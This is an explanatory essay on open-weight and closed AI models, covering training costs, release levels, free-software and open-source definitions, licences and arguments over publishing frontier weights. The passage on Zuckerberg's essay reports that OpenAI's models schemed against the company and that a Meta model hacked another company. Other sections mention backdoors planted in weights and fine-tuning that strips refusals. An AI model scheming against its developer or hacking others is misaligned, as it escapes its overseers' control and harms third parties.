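# Open and closed AI models, and whether the most capable ones can run on a personal computer

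## What a model consists of and how people reach it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, such as answers to questions, summaries and working software. Its developer can release it in two main ways. A closed model stays on the servers of the developer and a few chosen hosts, and everyone else uses it through an app or a paid interface. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file of numbers at its core, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the best-known American developers, keep their most capable models closed. The strongest downloadable models have mostly come from Chinese companies. RedMonk, a software-industry analyst firm, reports in its essay *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that the White House floated a ban in late July 2026 on American companies using these models.

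### Weights, tokens and the cost of training

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper on open-weight AI, explains that these numbers determine how heavily each part of the input counts, and so how the model behaves. Nobody writes weights by hand, and someone who read them would learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Large models have a great many weights. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

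Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and turns every token into numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A page of output takes several hundred rounds. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses different parts of its network for different tokens. It uses only 55 billion of its weights in any one round, but the computer has to store all of them.

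Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program feeds the model real text, has it predict each next token, measures how far off the prediction was, and nudges every weight to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. The French company Mistral gave its Large 4 model three extra weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the finished version, according to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

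Inference is everything after that: running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get output.

As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. So for a model that uses N weights per token and learns from D tokens, training takes roughly 6ND operations, while an exchange of T tokens takes roughly 2NT. The ratio is 3D/T, regardless of N. If the training text runs to ten trillion tokens and a question with its answer to one thousand, the training run takes as much computation as thirty billion such exchanges, not counting failed runs and experiments. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI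 Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The cost of inference still adds up, because a popular service handles an enormous number of exchanges and an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) can use far more than a thousand tokens on one job. On an internal software-engineering test, Amazon (2026) reports an average of $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task for Ergo. A small firm or a hobbyist can afford that, but not a frontier training run. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of the training and pays only for inference.

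### What a developer can publish or withhold

The weights are one part of a release, and Meta's publication of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 shows how the parts can be separated. The table is based on Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a companion post from the project that makes the software many developers use for training.

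| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What Meta offered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and alter it | All 816 billion, for download |
| Inference code | Turn the file of numbers into a working program | Support in several free programs, with faster routines for particular chips |
| Training code | Repeat or inspect the way the developer built the model | Tools for further training; no code for the original run |
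| Training data | Check what the model learned from; with the code, rebuild something like it | None in the announcement |
| Documentation | Learn how the developer tested the model and what it found | A model card and an account of the test methods, with a fuller report to follow |
| Licence | Know which uses the developer permits | The company's own licence, with limits on commercial use |

Meta's choices are typical. Özcan and colleagues note that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared the weights but withheld other critical components. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. Developers can have respectable reasons for withholding data, including competitive advantage and privacy,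 which Özcan and colleagues mention. Outsiders can use and modify nearly all of these models but, without the missing components, cannot reproduce them, which is one reason people argue over whether to call them "open source".

### From chat app to fully published model

Developers sometimes keep a model from the public. RedMonk recounts that Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model generally available because it feared what attackers would do with it. When the public does get access to a model, there are roughly four levels of access.

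The narrowest form of access is a chat app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The user types a message, OpenAI's servers run the model, and the app shows the reply. The company chooses the model version, instructions and filters, and can change them at any time.

Through a paid interface, or API, a customer's program sends text to the model and gets text back, and the customer pays by the token. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a list price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a thousand-token answer costs five cents, plus the charge for the question. The customer can build a product on the model but never holds a copy, and the developer can close the account.

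The third degree is downloadable weights, and Muse Spark Open is a current example. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their models, or from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta says two high-memory Apple desktop computers working together can run it. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the developer has no technical way to see what the user does with them or to take them back.

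A few organisations release a model's training data and code along with its weights. A Swiss public consortium did this with Apertus, which it trained on public supercomputers, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, did the same with its Olmo models. Outsiders can study how such a model was made and, with enough computing power, could build a near copy.

These degrees overlap in practice, because most people who use a large open-weight model never download it. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that such models can take significant computing resources and expertise to operate at scale. Companies that own the hardware therefore run them for others, which is called hosted inference. Seven hosts offered Muse Spark Open on its first day. Amazon gives Ergo's weights away and also sells access to the model on its own cloud,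 at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A customer of a hosted open-weight model sends text to somebody else's server, as a ChatGPT user does, but can move to another host or run the model in-house, and no single company can withdraw the model from everybody.

Who hosts a model also affects which protections its users get. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its paid interface do not automatically come with the weights, and that teams running Large 4 themselves must supply their own.

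### Fine-tuning

Anyone who holds the weights can also go on training them. Fine-tuning means training a model briefly on chosen examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a company's own code, until its behaviour shifts. By the arithmetic above, each token takes as much computation as in the original training, but ten million tokens of examples need only a millionth of the computation that ten trillion did. Some methods reduce this further by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning is very common. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网. Most of the American open models above 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, reformatted or hardware-specific versions of Chinese ones, as the financial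 news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from a Hugging Face study. Because that count includes file conversions as well as retraining, it is better evidence of where the large base models come from than of how much new work went into them. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the original developer added on purpose, including refusals to help with dangerous requests.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

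Publishing weights is an older practice than withholding them. RedMonk traces it back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019, the company initially withheld GPT-2's weights, citing concerns that included spam and offensive output, but released them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed. As the commercial value of the models became clear, other American developers also kept their best models closed.

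Chinese companies, by contrast, released their models' weights. DeepSeek drew the world's attention with the weights it released in December 2024, and by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The table lists the main publishers and a recent model from each.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | Source |
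|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | RedMonk |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 (27 billion, and a 2.4 trillion version under a stricter licence) | RedMonk |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5.3 | Hedlin |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Hedlin |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 (1 trillion) | *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | Meta |
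| Amazon | United States | Ergo (1.1 trillion) | Anews |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling (952 billion) | 华尔街见闻 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) | 华尔街见闻 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini are closed. The term "closed" describes models better than companies, because a company can keep one model closed and publish the weights of another. OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss, in 2025. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, which it makes by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model.

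Three of the entries in the table were new in autumn 2026, and they make Chinese models look less dominant than they did in the summer. Meta launched Muse Spark in the spring as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing", but had reversed that decision by October. Mistral had opened Large 4 by the start of November. At Amazon's 2025 conference, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," but the company released Ergo as an open-weight model at its 2026 conference. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, said customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign ones, Anews reported. Two days after the Ergo release, Nvidia announced a Nemotron 4 model, according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*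 (Martindale, 2026).

It is not clear that the lead among open models has changed. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks. Amazon ran many of those tests itself and had reason to prefer a different result, which makes Kimi's scores somewhat more credible. Ergo came first on Amazon's three private tests, which outsiders cannot check.

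Any such list goes out of date quickly because developers change their terms between versions. Moonshot put K3 under a tighter licence than K2, while Alibaba loosened the terms on its smaller Qwen model. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking, 51% were open in some way. RedMonk also found that Chinese developers typically released weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often took a hundred days or more, if they released them at all.

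Most people do not download the trillion-weight models. 华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face hosted more than three million public models by the autumn, and that among those of known size, models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, while models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Cumulative totals favour older models, and large models are recent, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people usually download small models.

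## Free as in speech or free of charge

People call both a basic ChatGPT account and one of those small models from Hugging Face free because neither costs anything. Since the 1980s, when the American programmer Richard Stallman began campaigning for what he called free software, programmers have also used the word for software that its users control. A company can charge for software that is free in this sense, and a lot of software that costs nothing doesn't qualify. The difference matters for AI because a chat app and a download, the two usual ways of getting a model without paying, give the user very different amounts of control.

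### The four freedoms

Stallman started the GNU Project in 1984 to write a free operating system, and in 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) to support it. Under the definition in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
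- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of their modified versions, which also requires the source code.

The numbering starts at zero for historical reasons. Around 1990 there were three freedoms, and the project then decided that the freedom to run the program was more basic, so it added that as freedom zero. A program that lacks any of the four is "nonfree" or "proprietary".

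The GNU Project distinguishes the two meanings of "free" with the slogan "free speech", not "free beer". French has separate words for them, *libre* and *gratuit*, so some people say "libre software" to avoid confusion. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman gives Photoshop, which is expensive, and the Uber app, which costs nothing, as examples of proprietary software. He calls the price a minor detail because either way the company that wrote the program decides what it does.

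Anyone may sell free software. Under the GNU definition, a program that bans commercial use is nonfree. Sellers can rarely charge much for copies, since the first buyer may give more away, and many businesses charge for support instead. Nobody has to publish the software they write, either. Stallman holds that a person who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs no one, because the freedoms belong to people who have received a copy. By that reasoning, a laboratory that trained a model purely for its own research could keep the weights private without wronging anyone.

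"Speech" in the slogan is an analogy for liberty. Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is* reproduces a statement in which the FSF called software freedom something everyone is entitled to, "just like freedom of speech". The comparison is moral, and the definition does not depend on a court treating software as speech. Whether the law protects the publication of model weights is a separate question.

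Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run a program for any purpose without telling the developer. It doesn't guarantee that the program will be useful. A program that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs is still free under the GNU definition, since users can remove the obstacle and share the repaired version. On that reading, a downloadable model that refuses some requests can be free as long as its users may retrain it to stop refusing. A licence clause forbidding the same requests would make it nonfree.

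### What counts as a model's source code

The source code of an ordinary program is easy to identify. Programmers write it in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the form the computer runs. Stallman describes an executable as a series of numbers that a human being can hardly understand, which is also a good description of model weights.

The GNU text defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes, and adds that whatever form a developer changes to develop the program is the source code of that version. The software that trains and runs a model has source code in the usual sense. The source code for the weights is harder to identify, because someone who wants to change them can either retrain the model on the training data or fine-tune the existing weights. The free-software community has argued since at least 2018 about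 whether the training data or the weights are the "preferred form".

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) said in a preliminary statement on 22 October 2024 that a machine learning application is free only if its training data and the scripts that process it also come with the four freedoms (*Free Software Supporter*, 2024). Kooyman and Siewicz, the FSF's executive director and licensing manager, explained the criteria in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels in February 2025. They said users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as add training to a finished one. Users would also need other things, including the model's structure, its starting values and the settings that control how fast it learns. The speakers conceded that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of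 source code, and they called the criteria a work in progress.

TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) summarises a related appeal that the FSF made in March 2026. The FSF was concerned that Anthropic had trained on a biography of Stallman whose licence requires derivative works to stay free. It urged Anthropic and other developers to give users the trained models, training configurations and source code.

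The best argument for requiring training data is that some changes to a model are impossible without it. Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, wrote on a mailing list that he expects most people who modify a large model to start from the weights, but that the most general way to modify one requires the full dataset and the programs that process it. For example, a hospital might want a version of a model that was never trained on certain discredited medical papers. Fine-tuning may suppress what the model learned from them, but only retraining without the papers produces that version.

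Data also matters for collaboration. A contributor to the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* observed that collecting and curating data seems to be most of the work on many nonfree models, and that outsiders can't join in if they can't see the dataset. Another argument for publishing the data concerns security. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that one critic, Giacomo Tesio, complained that somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in a model. Publishing the data would help with this mainly if someone retrained the model and compared the results, which hardly anyone could afford to do for a frontier model.

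The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a looser requirement in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, also from October 2024. The developer must release the weights and the code, but may describe the training data instead of publishing it. According to Mahinovs (2025), another Debian developer, the description must cover what the data was and how the model's developer acquired and processed it, in enough detail that a sufficiently skilled person could reproduce the data and then the model.

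In some countries, copyright law may let a developer train on texts that it could not lawfully republish, so a rule requiring developers to release their training data would exclude models the law allows. A contributor to the OSI's thread *Training data access* argued that training data explains much less about a model than source code does about a program. Source code describes a program completely, in a form people can read. A model performs the same calculations whether or not anyone knows what it was trained on, and having the data doesn't explain most of its decisions. The contributor also worried that everyone who passed on the model would have to keep the dataset available, and that a link to somebody else's copy might stop working.

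Fine-tuning is probably the strongest evidence on this side. Developers built Qwen's many derivatives without Alibaba's training data, so for them the weights were the preferred form for making changes.

LWN reports that critics in the OSI's consultation called the optional data a loophole that would weaken the meaning of "open source" everywhere else. Another problem is that nobody can be sure a description of the data is good enough until someone has tried to rebuild the model from it.

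The FSF and the OSI disagree less than it seems. An OSI supporter in the forum thread pointed to a passage where the FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons for withholding data, such as medical records. The FSF would still call the application nonfree, but says that using it "could be ethically excusable". Under the OSI's definition, the same application could qualify as open source if the records were described well enough. Both organisations would accept keeping the records private, but they disagree about whether the application could then be called free or open source.

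### Debian's argument with itself

Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, accepts software into its main archive only if it meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. In April 2025, Mo Zhou proposed that a model released without its original training data or training program should not count as meeting them, whatever its licence. Eight people seconded the proposal, which is published in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). According to an appendix, some of the models the proposal would exclude might pass the OSI's test.

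Mahinovs objected in the mailing-list debate that weights are more like map data than an executable. A navigation program loads a map, and a developer on a desert island with an offline copy can add the island or delete a country without redoing the surveys behind the map. In the same way, the developer can teach a model about the island without the original training data. He wanted Debian to accept models trained on generally available data that it cannot redistribute, as long as the training software is free and people can reliably obtain the exact data used. He thought this rule would encourage developers to document their data properly.

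Allbery (2025), a long-standing Debian developer, was unconvinced. He compared fine-tuning to using a software library without modifying it. People rarely want to change libc, the library that almost every Linux program relies on, but Debian still ships its source because sometimes they do. Any proprietary program would be better than nothing on the desert island, but Debian has never used that as its test. He also found the conclusion that training data isn't source code too convenient to trust. Debian probably can't handle training data the way it handles source code, he wrote, and he would rather admit that and decide what to do about it.

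In another message, Zacchiroli offered a third view. He suggested that a model may be the first kind of artefact with several "source codes", because users prefer the weights for fine-tuning and the data for retraining. On this view, Debian could decide how much to require while acknowledging that the data matters.

The strict rule would have had awkward results. Since 2001, Debian has included gnubg, a backgammon program whose playing strength comes from a small neural network. *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*, a conference talk by Pappacoda (2025), quotes Allbery's admission that the network's weights have no source code under the proposed definition, and that he had not given it much thought when he maintained the package. Nobody had cared about the missing source for more than twenty years. Developers also disagreed about whether the training data would have to be in Debian's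 archive. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a commenter, geofft (2025), pointed out that much publicly visible text has no free licence, so a model could have fully visible data and still fail.

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote. Debian did vote on AI in August 2026, but the vote did not settle the status of the models. The options in its *General Resolution* (2026) mainly concerned whether contributors may use AI tools in their work for the project. According to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, they may, if they do so responsibly.

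Size is an obstacle whatever Debian decides. Pappacoda notes that the original dataset for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, was 40 gigabytes, while the largest Debian package is one gigabyte. He thinks Debian cannot retrain today's large language models, though it might be able to retrain smaller ones. A later project trained the smallest version of GPT-2 in twenty minutes.

Of these positions, Zacchiroli's seems to best describe how people work. Developers go back to data when they build a new base model, but they also start from weights, as Mistral did when it finished Large 4. Someone with only the weights therefore has a real but partial version of freedom 1. They can alter the model in many ways, but they cannot rebuild it and are unlikely to be able to trace what it learned to particular documents.

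### Licences

Even a complete set of files is of limited use without a licence, which gives permission to use them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that, of the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, 223 used the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 used MIT. Both licences come from ordinary software, and both let anyone use, change, share and sell the work for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices with it. Apache 2.0 also gives permission to use the contributors' patents.

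Neither licence requires a developer to release everything used to build a model, so a company can put an Apache licence on a file of weights and withhold the data and the training code. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence it approves, but warns that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

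Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models, and it includes an acceptable-use policy, a list of things that users may not do with them. It also requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. Both terms fail the GNU test, because the policy restricts the purposes for which people may run the model and the size limit denies the freedoms to some users, though only a handful of very large companies. Meta's Muse Spark Open also has a company licence with commercial limits, but its Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, comes under Apache 2.0.

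"Responsible AI" licences, or RAILs, restrict use on ethical grounds and may forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. A committee of academic volunteers promotes them. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), a column by a member of the RAIL initiative, presents them as a route towards decentralised control of AI. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that a French government centre that advises digital regulators prefers highly open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

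In an April 2026 post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the FSF called these licences nonfree and unethical. It objects to their limits on what the software may be used for, which conflict with the definition of free software. It also argues that the licences don't require developers to provide what users need to control their own computing: the complete training inputs, the configuration settings, the trained model and the source code for training, testing and running it. A company could comply with a RAIL and still keep all the power over its users. The FSF would rather developers used copyleft, which requires anyone who passes on a work to pass on the same freedoms with it.

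Some Slashdot readers replied that copyleft is also a restriction. It is, but it applies when people distribute the work and leaves them free to run it for any purpose. Another reader made the stronger objection that governments have data and weapons ordinary users lack, so unlimited freedom of use may help governments far more than anyone else, though it is less clear that a licence would stop them.

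Chae and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, acknowledge that the present ones are weak. Developers can rarely detect a breach, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and had no real notice of. Some developers also undermine their own rules. Alibaba, for example, releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy, but the Apache licence has already granted broad rights and leaves no room for extra limits. Licences with use restrictions also rest largely on copyright, which requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think weights probably lack one, though no court has settled the question. If they are right, a RAIL would need a contract behind it to have much force. Copyleft on weights would have the same problem, so the FSF's preferred remedy is not obviously safer.

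### Openwashing

Critics use "openwashing" to describe advertising a model as open while withholding much of what openness usually means. Kooyman and Siewicz use "freewashing" for cases where a company appears to give users freedom through a system it designed to deny them that freedom. The OSI objects that when a developer withholds data and code, its choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, and those users may be unable to audit or repair it fully. It also cites a Hugging Face figure that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. A hidden flaw in one of them could therefore spread widely.

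The usual reply is that weights alone are valuable. The OSI accepts that they have immediate value because users can adopt a model without tying themselves to one vendor. Zhou, whose proposal would have kept such models out of Debian's main archive, still called their release under permissive licences "a generous act", given the cost of making them. A very strict standard would also leave little to call open, since none of the releases Mozilla checked included its data recipe.

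The criticism is fair when a company calls a weights-only release "open source", because programmers expect open-source work to come with what they need to rebuild it. The criticism is much weaker against "open-weight", the term Meta used for Muse Spark Open, because it describes the release fairly accurately, though many buyers will not know the difference between the two terms.

### Using somebody else's server

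The argument so far is about people who have a copy of a model. Most AI users don't, and Stallman makes a separate argument about them. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he describes "service as a software substitute", which means letting someone else's server do a job that you could in principle do by running a program yourself.

Stallman offers a thought experiment to identify such jobs. If you had free copies of all the software, whatever data you needed, and computers of any size, could you do the job entirely on those computers, without contacting anyone else's? If so, the computing is your own, and he thinks you deserve to control it. His clearest example is translating a letter. A chatbot's work on a summary or a piece of code would also pass the test. Buying something from a shop doesn't, because the shop has to take part.

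Stallman considers a user who sends computing work to a server worse off than one who runs a proprietary program on their own machine. The server's user has no copy of the program to examine or change, must hand over data to get an answer, and cannot stop the operator from changing the software. Stallman compares this to running a program with spyware and a back door. Free software on the server doesn't help the user, because only the operator gains control over it. He makes no exception for people who lack the necessary computer, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for AI because people often use a server for that very reason.

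Stallman makes an exception for people who rent a server and choose what software runs on it. They control the computing, so he counts the machine as theirs for this purpose, although he notes that data is less secure there than at home. The same distinction applies to open-weight models such as Muse Glimmer. A customer who sends prompts to a company that hosts the model gives up control, but can keep it by renting a bare machine and loading the weights there.

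Stallman warns that users who depend on a service have trouble leaving, which lets the operator raise its prices. This argument is weaker for open models than for most online services, because open weights let a dissatisfied customer move to another host. His other objections still apply, because any host receives the user's data and controls the software. Stallman advises refusing such services even when no free program can do the job. A reader who cares about freedom but needs the work done can accept his account of who is in control and may well use them anyway.

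### Four cases side by side

The table applies the four freedoms and the price test to four ways of using a model. In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, the GNU Project does not call services free or nonfree, so "no" in the first two columns means only that the user lacks that freedom over the model. Olmo is Ai2's fully published model.

| Test | No-charge closed chatbot | Paid interface to a closed model | Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0 weights) | Olmo (weights, code and data) |
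|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom 0: run it for any purpose | No; the company runs it on its own terms | No; the same applies | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom 1: study and change it | No | No; the customer can adjust only what the company allows | In part, by examining and fine-tuning the weights | Yes, including retraining, with enough computing power |
| Freedom 2: pass on copies | No; the user has none | No; the user has none | Yes | Yes for weights and code; rights in some of the training text may belong to others |
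| Freedom 3: pass on modified versions | No | No | Yes | Yes, with the same doubt about the text |
| Price | Nothing | A charge per token | Nothing for the weights | Nothing for the files |

The chatbot and Olmo cost the same, but they are at opposite ends of the table on every freedom. Paying for the interface provides convenience and perhaps better contract terms, but none of the four freedoms. Olmo comes closest to the FSF's standard, but it might still fall short of the strictest one because Ai2 cannot grant the four freedoms over web pages that other people wrote.

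Even when the weights are free of charge, the user still has to pay for hardware and electricity. The GNU definition doesn't cover this, since freedom 0 means that nobody forbids or stops a person from running the program, whether or not their computer is powerful enough to run it. Someone who can't afford the hardware can rent it by the hour and, by Stallman's test, still be in control.

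## The case for open models when the stakes are high

The free-software argument is that users should control their own computing, which applies as much to a backgammon program as to a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). People who want developers to publish even frontier models usually add four other arguments: that publication spreads power, lets outsiders find faults, equips defenders against attackers, and frees customers from depending on one supplier.

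All four appear in two documents from the summer of 2026. One is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July that the chip maker signed with 24 other organisations. The other is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August.

### Power

The argument about power goes back at least to 2015. In outline:

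- Premise 1: Advanced AI will give whoever controls it a large say over everybody else's future.
- Premise 2: Nobody can be trusted with that much power unless others can check it.
- Premise 3: Publishing a model's weights takes control of the model away from its developer and spreads it among many people.
- Conclusion: Developers should publish the weights of their most capable models.

OpenAI started as a non-profit with something like the first two premises. In the announcement of 11 December 2015, reproduced in full in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same words the next day. In the copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015), the sentence ends at "as possible", without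 "safely". The original made wide distribution conditional on safety, so nobody can fairly cite it as a promise to publish everything.

OpenAI's founders said they would encourage researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents, but they did not mention weights. They also wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. This is in tension with premise 2, because the public would have to trust that institution. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI had already changed its aim to building safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can) and spreading the *benefits* widely. A company can spread benefits while keeping the model to itself, for instance by offering a free chatbot.

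Zuckerberg took up the argument in 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 model. Time quoted his claim that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". A year later he was more hesitant, citing the risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. He then returned to the theme in a newspaper article, which the Washington Examiner summarised on 28 July in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and in the August essay.

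In the essay, Zuckerberg defends premise 2 by pointing out that people disagree about what is good. Any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', he writes, so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its owners meant. He would rather have people with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He says the same of cybersecurity and business. The most dangerous scenario, in his view, is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, whatever their reasons.

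The lawyer example is persuasive because a courtroom has a judge and rules that limit what either side can do to the other, but many contests have neither. If two people each have an excellent adviser on making a virus, their equal access does not stop either of them from releasing one. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, and does not claim that equal access is enough to deal with biological weapons. He proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appear.

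Zuckerberg also has to explain who checks the AI. Platformer objected that he fears someone monopolising these systems more than he fears people losing control of them, and pointed to reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company. Platformer's objection is a little unfair, since the essay has a passage on keeping control of self-improving AI. But that passage again relies on a balance of power, in which many agents with different owners check each other. That works only if the agents are different enough. If a million people run the same published weights, their agents will have the same faults unless someone trains them out.

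Premise 3 gets the least support in the essay, because Zuckerberg mostly proposes giving people access to models, not publishing them. Meta plans a personal agent for everyone, with a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. He promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, and an agent that follows the user's goals instead of the company's. These features would be valuable, but the agent would still run as a service on Meta's terms, so by Stallman's test the user would not control it. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source" in the essay's 6,542 words. On publication, Zuckerberg committed Meta only to releasing "some open source models soon", which it did in October with Muse Spark Open.

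### Weights without computing power

A critic can accept the first two premises and still say that publishing weights will not spread much power, because it does not change who has the computers. A university that downloads a model can run a few copies, while a laboratory with large data centres can run an enormous number and train the model's successor. Columbia Journalism Review made a similar point in 2024 when it wrote that anyone could run Llama, but that doing so took a lot of computing power.

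Zuckerberg's essay supplies evidence for the objection. He argues that criminals would not gain the upper hand because defenders will have more computing power and so get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If that is right, two parties with the same weights can have very unequal power. He also worries about a system that improves itself until it gets a hundred times more out of each gigawatt of electricity, and so outweighs everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, the other frontier laboratories and the cloud companies build a great deal of computing capacity and reserve most of it for ordinary people's goals. The public would then depend on how a few companies chose to use their machines, which is what premise 2 warns about.

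The objection is correct about scale, but some uses of a model do not need scale. Suppose a laboratory can run a million copies of its model and a university has machines for ten. Publishing the model takes the university from no copies to ten. Ten copies hardly count against a million for automated research, watching a whole population or training the next model, but they may be plenty for preparing a legal defence, testing a developer's claims about its own product or analysing a break-in.

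Publishing a model also lets customers choose which company hosts it. Cloud companies are few and large, but as long as several compete, each has less of a hold over its customers than a company that is the only source of a model.

Anyone who downloads a model gets only that model, though, and must wait for the developer to publish the next one. Meta has changed its policy on publishing models more than once since 2024. A developer can also publish one model and keep a better one for its own use, and then the public has no equally strong model with which to check the better one.

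So the argument from power supports a smaller conclusion than its advocates usually draw. Publishing weights ends the developer's ability to decide who may use a model and for what. Limiting the power that comes from running AI on a vast scale requires other measures as well, such as public computing facilities or restrictions on how the largest owners of computing power may use it. The July letter's signatories seem to agree in part, since they also ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

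### Scrutiny by outsiders

The second argument borrows from the history of open-source software:

- Premise 1: Outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss.
- Premise 2: They find more of them when they hold the weights than when they can only send the model questions.
- Premise 3: Finding these faults makes the models safer.
- Conclusion: Developers should publish the weights, especially of models on which a lot depends.

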